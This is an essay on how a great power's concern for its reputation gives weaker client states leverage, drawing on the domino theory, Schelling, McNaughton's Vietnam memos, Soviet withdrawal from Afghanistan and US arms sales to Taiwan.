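# Reputation and credibility as a source of client leverage over great-power patrons

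## How a great power's concern for its reputation can help a weaker ally

In many alliances, a great power (the patron) supplies protection, arms or money to a much weaker state (the client) that depends on this support. The patron does not always get the better of their bargains, even though the client needs the patron more than the patron needs the client. One explanation is reputation. If a patron's leaders believe that abandoning one client will make every other ally doubt them, they may keep supporting a client they would otherwise drop. A client that knows this has leverage, the ability to obtain concessions that the patron would not otherwise make.

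The encyclopedia entry *Client state* defines a client as any state that is economically, politically or militarily subordinate to a more powerful one, including puppet states and protectorates. A puppet state has no policy of its own to bargain for. The clients that matter here have their own governments and aims, and can say no. Michael Handel, a political scientist who described relations between weak states and great powers as those of client and patron, argued that a weak state runs considerably less danger in such an alliance than it did in the age of empires. It can accept the protection, keep its independence and press for more.

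Clients can press their patrons in several ways. William James, in *Influencing the United States*, sorts the tactics of America's junior allies into bargaining, lobbying (including through diasporas), and political and institutional bonding. Some clients also matter because of their location. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, points out that a strong state can depend on weak allies indirectly. The United States did not rely on Western Europe for its own defence in the way Western Europe relied on the United States, but it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. The argument from reputation concerns clients that have little of this strategic value left.

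### The client that is worth little in itself

At least one American official saw South Vietnam as close to being such a client. John McNaughton (1965), in *A Pentagon Official Observes the Situation in South Vietnam*, ranked the reputation of the United States above its other stake in the country, "buffer real estate" near Thailand and Malaysia. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) reports that another Defense Department memo from the same year assigned 70 percent of the justification for staying to America's reputation and only 30 percent to direct strategic and humanitarian reasons.

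McNaughton's best estimate was that the United States was losing South Vietnam, and he expected a government "not unfriendly" to the communist North within about two years. He thought American reputation would suffer least if Washington kept up its support while the generals in Saigon went on behaving "like children". He assumed that onlookers would consider whose fault the defeat was, and hoped they would blame the client. The draft is good evidence of what one official thought, since he was not making a speech. It does not show whether onlookers would have reasoned that way, or whether Saigon gained anything from Washington's worry.

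The usual analysis of alliances makes a weak client's position look poor. It focuses on two fears, abandonment and entrapment, which Snyder traces to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support when it is needed. Entrapment happens when a state is drawn into an ally's war over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Firm support, for example, reassures an ally but may also embolden it to pick a fight.

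Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, summarise the common view that weaker allies worry more about abandonment, because they have no other ally to turn to, while stronger allies worry more about entrapment. On their account, though, entrapment is usually a modest problem for a patron, because a strong state has the means to refuse. A highly dependent client can hardly threaten to leave.

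So the client has almost nothing to threaten the patron with. Concern for reputation changes this, because the patron's leaders think that if the patron left, its other allies and its enemies would respond in ways that hurt it, so the client would not have to hurt it alone.

### Credibility with no record behind it

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing "credibility" from "reputation", two terms people often use interchangeably. Credibility is how likely others think an actor is to carry out a promise or a threat. Reputation is a belief about an actor's lasting character that others draw from its past conduct and use to predict what it will do next. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines the terms in much the same way. Past conduct is only one source of credibility.

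A promise to defend an ally can be highly credible even if the country making it has no reputation for keeping promises. For example, a country that became independent six months ago, and has never fought a war or honoured a treaty, might promise to defend a small neighbour against attack. If all the drinking water for its capital came from a reservoir just over the border in that neighbour's territory, everyone would believe the promise, because they could see what would happen to the capital without the reservoir.

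If the same country promises to defend an island a thousand miles away, where it has no trade and no bases, nobody can see why it would fight. Onlookers would like to judge the promise by what the country did after making similar ones, but it has never made one before.

Past conduct therefore matters most where the patron's visible interest is weakest, so a client of little value is the natural place to look for reputational leverage. But the example also gives a reason to doubt the patron's fear. If the country later abandons the island, onlookers can easily conclude that the island was not worth a war, and they learn very little about what the country would do over the reservoir. Abandoning a client that everyone knows to be unimportant may be weak evidence of whether a patron will keep promises widely recognized as important.

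The kind of reputation matters too. Most of the research concerns resolve, the willingness to accept losses and risks rather than back down. Dafoe and colleagues define a reputation for resolve as a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. They distinguish it from a "signaling reputation", a reputation for doing what one says one will do, and from a reputation as a reliable ally. A patron can have one of these reputations without the others. For example, a patron that tells a client for years that it will not fight over a particular border, and then does not fight, has shown little resolve but has kept its word.

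In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler criticize recent scholarship for concentrating on resolve, neglecting other types of reputation, and paying little attention to the psychology of the person doing the judging. But Joshua Byun, speaking for the Cato Institute, uses survey data to argue that a country can be credible without a reputation for resolve.

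### Five premises

The case for a client's reputational leverage is a chain of claims, and people who accept or reject it as a whole often have only one or two of the links in mind. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Others observe the patron abandoning the client.
2. They treat the abandonment as evidence about the patron's character.
3. They conclude that the patron's other promises are worth less.
4. The patron expects this and wants to avoid it.
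5. The client can exploit that wish.

The first premise requires onlookers to have thought there was a commitment to break, even though the end of an alliance is itself hard to hide. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims (as the Diaoyu). Staying out of a fight over the islands would harm the United States if China, Japan or even governments in Latin America understood its promise to defend Japan as covering them, but would do little harm if nobody did. A humiliation also usually does more damage when each observer knows that the others saw it. A client that fears abandonment therefore has a reason to get promises made in public, and to complain in public when they look shaky.

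As for the second premise, onlookers can attribute the patron's departure either to weakness of will or to circumstances, such as a corrupt client, an unwinnable war or small stakes. McNaughton was trying to persuade them that circumstances were the reason. A patron that can do this has less to fear from leaving.

The third premise is the interdependence of commitments, the claim that keeping or breaking one promise changes how others judge the rest. President Eisenhower's falling dominoes are its most famous image. According to Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020), leaders think that if their state deserts one ally in a crisis, the others will expect the same treatment. Henry questions whether allies want indiscriminate loyalty, as opposed to an ally that will neither desert them nor drag them into a war.

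A client can press its patron because breaking a promise to one ally can damage the patron's other commitments. The same link may also make the patron's promises worth having. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a kind of collateral. By staking future benefits on a promise, a state gives itself a reason to keep it, and others can see that reason and believe the promise. If breaking a promise to a minor ally damaged nothing else, the ally would have very little reason to rely on it.

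The fourth premise, that leaders worry about their reputations, has the strongest support of the five. Dafoe and colleagues find that scholars agree on it even when they doubt that observers draw the inferences leaders fear. But some of the commonly cited evidence is poor. Foreign Policy's *America Has an Unhealthy Obsession With Credibility* (2022) observes that someone will invoke credibility in almost any American debate, from Ukraine and Taiwan to trade. This shows that the appeal is useful in arguments, since a politician who wants to stay in a war for other reasons can still say that the nation's credibility is at stake. Private papers such as McNaughton's are better evidence of what leaders worry about.

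Leaders also differ in how much they care about reputation. Dafoe and colleagues describe a comparison of American presidents from the South with presidents from elsewhere. The South's "culture of honor" is supposed to make men care more about a reputation for resolve, and the differences in how the two groups used force and how their disputes ended were consistent with that idea. If some leaders do care more, the same client should find them easier to press.

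The fifth premise is that a client can exploit its patron's concern for reputation. Dafoe and colleagues note that governments often threaten another state's reputation or status to compel or deter it. A client can do the same by preparing to accuse its patron of breaking faith. According to a book passage quoted in The American Conservative, a magazine critical of American commitments abroad, the consistency of this concern is what helps small states. If they can count on Washington to protect its reputation every time, they can plan around it.

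A patron can limit this leverage by keeping its commitment vague. Snyder observes that a weak and ambiguous commitment strengthens a state's bargaining power over its ally, whereas a firm and explicit one strengthens its position against an adversary. The patron cannot get both advantages from the same promise, because the client can later invoke a clear public pledge that was meant to deter the adversary. Concern for its reputation can keep a patron in a war, but it can also help a client that wants to hold the patron back. Peh and colleagues argue that weaker allies afraid of entrapment appeal to third parties partly so that escalating alone would do more harm to the patron's reputation.

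### What the patron believes and what is true

The client's leverage depends only on premises 4 and 5, which are about the patron and the client. Premises 1 to 3, which are about what other governments see and think, don't have to be true, because a patron acts on the loss it expects, whether or not that loss would occur.

Suppose a patron gets 2 units of benefit a year from a client and spends 5 supporting it. On those figures alone, it should leave and save 3. But its leaders believe that leaving would lose them 10 in their other relationships. If we call this expected reputational loss R, staying is better than leaving by R minus 3, or 7, and the leaders would accept further demands up to that amount before they preferred to leave. How much of the 7 the client gets depends on bargaining.

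That calculation did not use the true loss. If other governments would not have cared and the true loss was zero, the client can still demand just as much, and the patron wastes 3 a year plus whatever it concedes. If the true loss was 10, the leaders were right to stay. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. If they expect no loss, they will leave to save 3, and if the true loss is 10, they end up 7 worse off. In that case premises 1 to 3 were all correct, but the client still had no reputational leverage because the patron's leaders did not fear the loss.

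Whether the patron is wise to meet its client's demands therefore depends on premises 1 to 3, and on how large the damage from refusing would be compared with the burden of complying. Evidence that leaders care about reputation, and that clients benefit from this, is not enough to show that complying is wise.

A patron may have trouble finding out that its fear for its reputation is groundless, because if it always supports its client, it never sees what would have happened had it left. The informative cases are those in which patrons did leave, but these are not a random sample, since a patron is more likely to leave when it expects little harm from doing so. Dafoe and colleagues warn of selection effects of this kind throughout the study of reputation.

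Two things complicate the distinction between what the patron believes about its reputation and what is true. First, the belief can be partly self-fulfilling. According to Dafoe and colleagues, what counts as a test of resolve depends on what the governments concerned have come to expect. A patron that announces for ten years that its reputation is at stake in a small country may therefore lead other governments to judge it by what happens there. Second, some leaders want honour for its own sake, not only for the benefits it brings. Such a leader might refuse to abandon a client even if persuaded that no other government would think less of the patron for it. Evidence about premises 1 to 3 would then do little to reduce the client's leverage.

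An AI system could also be a patron if it were powerful enough to protect or supply weaker parties. Its clients would have a strong incentive to tell it that its reputation was at stake. Their leverage would depend on whether it expected to damage its reputation by failing to support them, and on how much it cared about that damage. It might care more or less about its reputation than human leaders do.

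## The domino theory and the belief that commitments stand or fall together

The domino theory is the claim that the loss of one state brings the loss of others. Its name comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's answer at a press conference on 7 April 1954, when a reporter asked him about the importance of Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) to the free world. France was losing a war there to communist-led forces, who had surrounded a French army at Dien Bien Phu.

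Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, first cited Southeast Asia's tin, tungsten and rubber. He added that Asia had already lost some 450 million people to communist dictatorship. He then described a row of dominoes in which knocking over the first makes it certain that the last will "go over very quickly". The dominoes were, in order, Indochina, Burma, Thailand, "the Peninsula" (Malaya) and Indonesia. He said their loss would outflank the defensive island chain of Japan, Formosa (Taiwan) and the Philippines, and threaten Australia and New Zealand. Japan would also lose the region as a trading partner and have to trade with communist countries to survive.

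### Material and psychological dominoes

Eisenhower's answer was almost entirely about material effects. The winner takes territory, bases, raw materials and trade, and is then better placed to take the next country. He did not mention what anyone would think of American promises. But people who later used the domino image often had a psychological mechanism in mind, in which observers lose confidence in a patron that lets a client fall, so its other allies make terms with the winner and its enemies push harder.

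Under the material mechanism, a country rich in tin helps whoever conquers it, whether or not anyone had promised to defend it, and the danger is greatest for the conquered country's neighbours. The psychological mechanism requires a promise, or something that observers take for one, but it could do damage on the other side of the world.

A client with no useful ports, mines or borders has little to bargain with if its patron fears only material losses, and the patron can limit the damage by fortifying the country next door. Fortifying the neighbour doesn't repair a broken promise, though, so it doesn't help a patron that fears for its reputation.

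A leader can believe the domino theory and still think that defending the first domino is not worth it. France pressed Eisenhower to intervene in Indochina, but he eventually decided not to, and the French army surrendered in early May, according to the introduction to *President Eisenhower Explains the Domino Theory, 1954*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that he told reporters on 29 April that the United States would go to war only through constitutional processes, including a declaration of war by Congress, and that it had to steer between the unacceptable and the unattainable.

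### Schelling's case for interdependence

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the psychological mechanism in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the second chapter, "The Art of Commitment," he notes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen did doubt they would defend France. Washington therefore had to work to make that promise believable.

Schelling argued that the United States had commitments in so many places mainly because its threats were interdependent. If it failed to carry out one threat, the Soviets would stop believing the others. He thought it would be bad if Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians considered Americans cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets did.

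He illustrated the point by imagining that the United States let the Soviets have California. It could then no longer persuade them that it would defend Oregon, Florida or Maine. If the Americans fought when the Soviets reached for Texas, the Soviets could complain of a breach of promise, because the Americans had practically told them they could have Texas.

The example is persuasive because California and Texas are so alike. Schelling knew that most foreign commitments are less alike. He doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Great Britain, however many treaties it signed. He also thought it apparently had little commitment to Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1956. So on his account, a retreat does the most damage to promises that observers put in the same class, which is a much narrower claim than that all commitments stand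 or fall together.

Schelling also thought that outsiders' talk helps create these classes. For a decade, Western officials had spoken of China as though it were as much a part of the Soviet system as Siberia. He argued that this obliged Moscow to treat an attack on China as an attack on itself.

Schelling's discussion of India shows what the interdependence of commitments means for a client. He wrote that any American commitment to save India from Communist China was mainly meant to restrain China and preserve confidence in American deterrence all the way to Europe, rather than to serve the Indians. A patron with these motives may defend a client it doesn't like or has no treaty with. But the client may have little say in how it is defended, and Schelling noted that a victim might prefer that nobody fight over it at all.

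Schelling thought the Korean War justified the belief that commitments stand or fall together. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American leaders suspected that the invasion was a test of their resolve, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues (2019) recall in *Roundtable XI-10* that Schelling called the tens of thousands of deaths in the war "undoubtedly worth it" because he considered Soviet expectations about American behaviour among the most valuable things the United States possessed.

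But Korea fits Schelling's own theory badly. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, and Schelling conceded that nobody could confidently have guessed in May 1950 what Washington would do. If so, staying out would not have meant abandoning a position that the United States had always claimed it would defend. The Soviets might have learned something about places of similarly doubtful status, but much less about Berlin. Schelling's best reply is that Acheson had also mentioned obligations to the United Nations that would cover a country like South Korea. Even then, to show that the war was worth fighting, he would need to estimate what the Soviets would have concluded had America stayed out, and how much harm that would have done.

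### McNaughton's percentages

Schelling was directly connected to the planning of the Vietnam War as an adviser to John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense whose worries about American reputation were discussed earlier. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* notes that the extent of his involvement is unclear and that he later denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy.

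McNaughton also wrote the memo that gave reputation a weight of 70 percent. In Hostos Community College's copy of *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), a first draft dated 24 March, he divided the American aims as follows:

| Weight | Aim |
|---|---|
| 70% | Avoid a humiliating defeat, for the sake of America's reputation as a guarantor |
| 20% | Keep South Vietnam, and then adjacent territory, out of Chinese hands |
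| 10% | Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better, freer way of life |

Eisenhower stressed what the communists would gain by taking the region. Eleven years later, McNaughton gave that consideration 20 percent of the weight and gave most of the rest to what others would think of the United States. He added that the aim was not to "help a friend".

The percentages are McNaughton's rough judgement, which changed over time. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had approved a statement by McNaughton in January 1965 that the real goal was to contain China. Still, others shared McNaughton's concern about humiliation. An account at Famous Trials, a website of documents on celebrated court cases, says that "humiliation", or phrases meaning the same thing, appeared in countless memoranda that spring and summer.

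McNaughton listed four audiences for American conduct: the communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public. He wanted the United States to look like a "good doctor" who had kept its promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied", even if the patient died. A patron that thinks this way has a reason to help its client, but it can leave without winning once observers agree that it has done enough.

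He also planned for failure. Washington could publicize what made South Vietnam a hopeless special case, including its long, porous borders, its lack of administrators and the mess the French had left behind. It could use the next coup or anti-American outburst as an occasion to withdraw, and begin visible efforts elsewhere, such as shoring up Thailand.

Yet he thought a negotiated exit at that moment carried an "overwhelming" risk of humiliation. One of his options was to send large ground forces, partly to show the world how far the United States would go to fulfil its commitments, but he noted that it would be difficult to remove the troops later without admitting defeat. So a patron that escalates to protect its reputation can increase its expected reputation cost, R, and with it the client's leverage, which South Vietnam's President Nguyen Van Thieu later found useful.

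### Gorbachev and Afghanistan

Soviet leaders reasoned similarly about Afghanistan, which they invaded in December 1979 to support a communist government. Kalinovsky (2009), in *A long goodbye*, argues that they began looking for a way out soon afterwards, but that the war dragged on because they feared for Moscow's reputation as leader of the communist world and supporter of national liberation movements.

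By November 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Soviet troops out of Afghanistan within two years at most. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev (1986) in *Politburo on Afghanistan*, he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the United States would not send forces into Afghanistan if the Soviets left. Marshal Akhromeyev agreed. So the main material danger, an American base on the Soviet Union's southern border, seemed small to them.

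Three months later Gorbachev explained why he couldn't simply leave and blame his predecessors. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 23 February 1987* (1987) record him telling his colleagues that India and African states would be concerned. They thought a quick withdrawal would damage Soviet authority, and they warned that imperialism would go on the offensive if the Soviets fled. Gorbachev was reporting what friendly governments had told him, so he had some grounds for thinking that others cared. But what governments say while a patron is deciding whether to stay is poor evidence of what they will do after it leaves.

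Gorbachev also gave a domestic reason, that the families of the million Soviet soldiers who had been to Afghanistan would ask what the sacrifices had been for. A History News Network review of Kalinovsky's work likewise says that he slowed the withdrawal both to shore up his allies' morale and to fend off conservatives in Moscow. The surviving papers do not show which reason mattered more. Both sets of notes come from the Gorbachev Foundation, which a reviewer on an LSE blog suspects of disclosing documents selectively. The reviewer finds it suspicious that the official record does not mention how the war affected policy towards Eastern Europe, where the Soviets had even more to lose.

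The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *A Remarkable Realism on Afghanistan* predicted that the defeat would reverberate through Soviet satellites and clients, and that the government in Kabul would probably not last as long as Thieu's had in Saigon. The Kabul government survived for just over three years, compared with about two for Thieu's after American troops went home. It fell in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, saw no obligation to support it.

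Communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe in 1989, after Gorbachev had let it be known that he would not use Soviet troops to keep them in power. His position probably mattered more to a Polish or Hungarian communist than anything that happened in Kabul, even though the collapse looks like the reverberation that the domino theory predicts.

### Southeast Asia after 1975

The fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 is the closest thing to a test of Eisenhower's prediction. Three countries became communist that year. The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, on 17 April. North Vietnamese troops entered Saigon on 30 April, and the communist Pathet Lao completed their takeover of Laos in December.

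Cambodia and Laos are the domino theory's strongest evidence, but mostly for the material mechanism. The wars in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos had long been fought as one. Hanoi ran its supply routes through both neighboring countries, and it armed and fought alongside the Pathet Lao. Phnom Penh fell before Saigon, so Saigon's fall could not have caused it, though the American withdrawal from the region contributed to both. Confidence did matter in Laos, where anti-communist ministers and generals fled within weeks of Saigon's fall. But they had good reason to despair whatever they thought of American reliability, because the army that had just won in Vietnam was already in their country.

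Burma, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia did not become communist in turn. Eisenhower had assumed that each communist gain would strengthen a single bloc, but the communist states fought each other. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later. One of Eisenhower's material fears did come true when the Soviet navy began using the former American base at Cam Ranh Bay in 1979. But Japan didn't have to turn to the communist countries to survive, and Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia kept selling their tin and rubber.

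Confidence in the United States fell somewhat. In 1975 both Thailand and the Philippines opened diplomatic relations with China, and Thailand asked American forces to leave its territory. One would expect such adjustments from governments that think their patron is less likely to help them. But the adjustments were limited. The Philippines kept its American bases until the early 1990s, and neither country gave up its alliance with Washington. Later sections consider whether allies in Europe lost faith or Soviet leaders concluded that America would back down elsewhere.

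Defenders of the war reply that South Vietnam's fall in 1975 was not a fair test of the domino theory, because other Southeast Asian countries had had ten years to prepare. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister at the time, argues in his memoir *From Third World to First* (2000) that the American intervention failed in Vietnam but bought time for the rest of the region. In 1965, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines all faced communist insurgents, and Indonesia had one of the largest communist parties in the world. By 1975, the Indonesian army had destroyed that party, killing hundreds of thousands of people, and five non-communist states had formed the regional association ASEAN.

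This reply has some force. Thailand's survival in 1975 cannot refute it, because nobody can know what would have happened without American troops in 1965. But its defenders need to show that the troops made the difference, and Indonesia's turn against communism, which mattered most, had strong domestic causes.

Even if Lee was right, his argument offers little support for reputational leverage. The neighbours gained time because American soldiers tied down Vietnamese ones and the war helped nearby economies. And if those neighbours had become strong enough by 1975, South Vietnam mattered less to its patron by then than it had at the start of the war, so a patron persuaded by Lee should have grown more willing to leave.

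### Balancing and bandwagoning

*Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection edited by the political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder, examines how states respond to a rising threat. They can "bandwagon" by joining the stronger side, or "balance" by arming or allying against it. The psychological version of the domino theory assumes that most states will bandwagon, but the contributors mostly find that balancing is more common. If they are right, each victory by the threatening state frightens more states into resisting, which makes its next victory harder.

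Stephen Walt, one of the contributors, argues that states are more likely to bandwagon if they are weak, close to the threat and without allies who could help in time, or if they think concessions will satisfy the stronger side. In the same volume, Deborah Larson argues that leaders whose governments are insecure at home may accept a dominant neighbour's protection to stay in office.

Laos in 1975 met most of these conditions, but Thailand met few of them, and it balanced against Vietnam even though it had moved away from its patron. Thailand had a larger population, a functioning army and, after Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, a powerful new partner in China, which needed Thai help against Vietnam. China cut back its support for Thailand's communist rebels, and the rebellion faded in the early 1980s.

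The finding weakens a client's warning that all its neighbours will go over to the enemy, but it doesn't show that a patron can leave everywhere without consequences. States balance more readily when they have someone to balance with, and the United States still had ships, bases and allies in the region after 1975.

Jervis adds that a patron's retreat can make its next retreat less likely. A government that believes it has lost face has a reason to be firmer the next time. In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodia's new rulers seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Gerald Ford sent in the Marines. An adversary who knows that American leaders believe in the domino theory should hesitate to take one American defeat as a sign that the United States will back down again.

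### Why some leaders believe it

Presidents with the same advisers and archives have differed on how much reputation is worth. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo attributes much of this difference to self-monitoring, a personality trait that describes how much people adjust the way they present themselves to suit their audience. She argues that high self-monitors, who care a lot about image and status, are more willing to fight for a reputation for resolve. She finds that the trait makes the most difference among doves, whom she defines as leaders who doubt that force works.

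She tested this in several ways, including two survey experiments described in the book's chapter *Microfoundations*, one on two thousand American adults and the other on a representative sample of Israeli Jews. In both, respondents' self-monitoring and general attitudes to force together produced systematic differences in their support for using it.

In *Fighting for face*, Haslam (2019) had sixty-eight historians fill in a standard self-monitoring questionnaire on the presidents they had studied, from Truman to George W. Bush. She measured hawkishness from the content of foreign policy speeches. Presidents who scored high on self-monitoring were about twice as likely to initiate militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Their disputes were also more likely to end in America's favour.

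Bill Clinton scored highest on self-monitoring, though he was a dove. According to Haslam, concern for America's reputation for resolve kept him in Somalia even as the mission became deeply unpopular at home. The book portrays Jimmy Carter, a dove who scored low, as relying on principle over persuasion. When the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, a high self-monitor, urged him to pick fights to look tough.

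In 2013, Barack Obama declined to strike Syria after its government used chemical weapons, although he had called such use a "red line". Colgan and colleagues see this as implicit disagreement with Schelling. Obama made the disagreement explicit in 2016, telling *The Atlantic* that dropping bombs to prove one's willingness to drop bombs was about the worst reason for using force. A client whose only argument was American credibility would have had little leverage over him. But his presidency came too late for the historians' survey, so there is no self-monitoring score to confirm that this trait explains his view of credibility.

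Eleven presidents is a very small sample, and the historians who filled in the questionnaire already knew which of them had started fights, which could have biased their ratings. Colgan and colleagues raise other doubts. Carla Martínez Machain asks whether high self-monitors take threats to their country's reputation personally, as the theory assumes, or whether some can separate it from their own. She also notes that none of the presidents met the criteria for a low self-monitoring hawk, one of the theory's four types.

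Kenneth Schultz objects that there are now too many explanations based on leaders' personal characteristics. One could say that Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam because he was a Southerner, because he had served in the military but seen little combat, because he thought that most threats come from external aggression, or because he was a high self-monitor. The evidence suggests that leaders differ in lasting ways, but it is too weak for a client to work out from a personality test how much it can demand.

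### Conviction and pretext

Shiping Tang, a political scientist, finds it striking that so many leaders share this belief. In *Reputation, Cult of Reputation, and International Conflict* (2005), he calls it a "cult of reputation", a conviction that leaders hold whether or not the evidence supports it. He argues that reputations for resolve have trouble forming because no authority stands above states to protect them. A government that wrongly assumes a rival will back down again may end up in a disastrous war, so a prudent government prepares for the rival to stand firm, whatever it did last time.

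Tang's argument, which is about adversaries, explains why one retreat might not embolden them. It is less reassuring about allies. An ally that prepares for the worst will assume that its patron may desert it, and bad news about the patron could confirm that assumption. Tang can answer that such an ally would have prepared for desertion anyway.

A more cynical view is that leaders talk about credibility to cover some other motive. The historian Fredrik Logevall, in *Choosing War* (1999), argues that the credibility at stake for Johnson in Vietnam was partly his own and his party's. Johnson feared the personal humiliation of losing a war and what his opponents at home would make of it. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, describes a similar incentive for presidential candidates, who take more hawkish positions than voters want in order to look like strong leaders. A president who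 needs to look strong has an obvious reason to invoke national credibility, though Friedman does not claim that such talk is a pretext.

McNaughton put America's reputation first even in a private memo, which is evidence that concern for reputation was not only a pretext. Yet he included the American public among his audiences, just as Gorbachev worried about what Soviet citizens would say. For both men, fears about foreign observers and fears about their own people favored the same course, so we can't tell from their words alone how much each fear contributed.

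A president's motive for keeping a commitment matters most to the client when circumstances change. Winning an election does not remove a president's fear for the country's reputation abroad, but the client's leverage may disappear after the election if he kept the commitment to avoid embarrassment before the voters.

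## How clients turn the fear into concessions, and when they fail

A simple model gives the most a patron will concede to keep a client it would otherwise drop. Let v be the client's value to the patron, c the cost of supporting the client and R, as before, the reputation cost the patron expects if it leaves. The patron gets v − c if it stays and −R if it leaves, so it stays as long as v + R is at least c. If the client then demands something extra, the patron would rather concede than leave as long as the concession costs it no more than v + R − c.

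With the figures used earlier (v = 2, c = 5, R = 10), that limit is 7, and if R is 0 the patron leaves. If the leaders believe R is 10 but it is really 4, they are still right to stay, because staying loses them 3 before any concessions and leaving would lose them 4. But they should concede at most 1. If the client persuades them to concede the full 7, they lose 10 in all, 6 more than if they had left.

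### Why clients seldom get the maximum

The 7 is only an upper limit, because it rests on the assumption that the patron must either meet the client's demand or leave. Usually the patron can also refuse and stay. If nobody outside the alliance notices the refusal, the patron loses nothing by it, however much it fears abandoning the client. So when R is large, a client may keep the support it already has without gaining any more.

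To get more, the client has to make the refusal itself damaging to the patron. If q is the damage from a visible refusal, the patron will concede up to the smaller of q and v + R − c. If other allies would only grumble when the patron turned down a request for fighter jets, q might be 2, and the client could get 2 of the possible 7. The client can get more by persuading onlookers that no loyal patron would turn down such a request, because refusing then looks like abandonment and q rises towards R.

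The client also suffers if the patron leaves, often far more than the patron does. One standard prediction, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950, is that two bargainers who can trade value one for one will each gain the same amount compared with a breakdown. Suppose a breakdown means the patron leaves, and its support is worth b to the client. If the patron concedes x, it gains 7 − x by staying and the client gains b + x. These gains are equal when x is (7 − b)/2. If b is 3, the client gets a concession worth 2. If b is 21, x is −7, so the client has to make concessions instead.

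Real bargains are messier, but the side with more to lose from a breakdown generally gets worse terms. A government that would lose a war without its patron has a very large b. Its best hope is to convince the patron that it would rather fall than concede, or that its parliament and army would not let it concede.

### Making abandonment look expensive

In his 1971 article *The Big Influence of Small Allies*, the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that small allies could take advantage of the American commitment to stop dominoes from falling (as summarised in Spindel 2023, *Arms for influence?*). He thought they should play the loyal ally, because a loyal ally can criticise its patron and ask for more without endangering the alliance.

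In a version of this tactic that Spindel calls "loyalty coercion", the client complains that its patron is abandoning or mistreating it, and the patron concedes more than it wanted to, to prove otherwise. The client needs a patron that thinks its commitments are connected and an audience that will take the complaint seriously. It can use the tactic without withholding anything the patron wants, such as a base or a vote at the United Nations.

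In the 1960s, American officials worried that if they cut military aid to West Germany, the other European allies would lose confidence in American protection. Israel had more trouble raising the same worry. It spoke of its "special relationship" with Washington, echoing the phrase used for Britain's, but the European allies did not think Israel's fate foreshadowed their own and regarded it as a customer for their arms. King Hussein of Jordan used American fears about an adversary instead, by raising the prospect of buying Soviet weapons. The Americans thought he was genuinely pro-Western, but they armed him partly because they feared that a refusal would show Moscow that it could win Jordan over.

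Clients can also raise R well before any quarrel by asking for a treaty, a summit or a presidential statement, and by describing their own case as the one by which the world will judge the patron. Weapons can serve the same purpose. Spindel (2025) argues in *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?* that arms transfers signal political alignment. A patron that sends jets to quiet a complaint may therefore make its commitment more visible and become easier to pressure next time.

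The political scientist Christopher Fettweis concludes that the concern with credibility reduces American power, because it hands control over events to junior partners. The American Conservative's *"Credibility" and Clients*, which quotes him, adds that American hawks help clients win concessions. When a client government complains of neglect, hawks cite the complaint as proof that credibility is slipping, and officials hurry to placate the client. The article objects that such complaints prove only that the client wants more. The objection has merit, because a client has the same reason to complain whether or not other governments see any loss of American credibility.

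Much of the influence of small allies has nothing to do with reputation. One example is diaspora lobbying, which is on James's list, an update of Keohane's. If voters with relatives in the client state can punish a president at the polls, he may support that state even if he expects no foreign government to care whether he does. To show that a patron made a concession to protect its reputation, a researcher has to rule out such explanations.

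Spindel describes two ways a patron can fight back. It can argue with the client over what the patron's actions mean, or it can do something visible that makes the client's complaint look false. When Washington cut military aid in the latter half of the Cold War, it announced that the cuts were worldwide so that no single ally could claim to be the target, and this cost much less than sending jets.

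### Taiwan and Pakistan

Spindel tests her argument on American arms sales to two allies whose main enemies the United States was courting. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States, opposed communism loudly and offered its bases for the Vietnam War. After Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, went secretly to Beijing in July 1971, Taiwanese officials began to remind the Americans of all this. In 1974 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Ford that the friendship between their countries set an example for America's other allies in Asia and the Pacific.

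Washington kept supplying Taiwan with weapons. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, it let Taiwan build the F-5E fighter. Taiwan received F-104 fighters in 1975, and new sales of missiles, aircraft and helicopters followed in 1976. American officials said privately that they did not want to continue, since each sale hurt their talks with Beijing. Kissinger said, "The US does not need Taiwan," which suggests a low v, and explained that the problem was how a sudden reversal would look to other countries, which suggests a high R.

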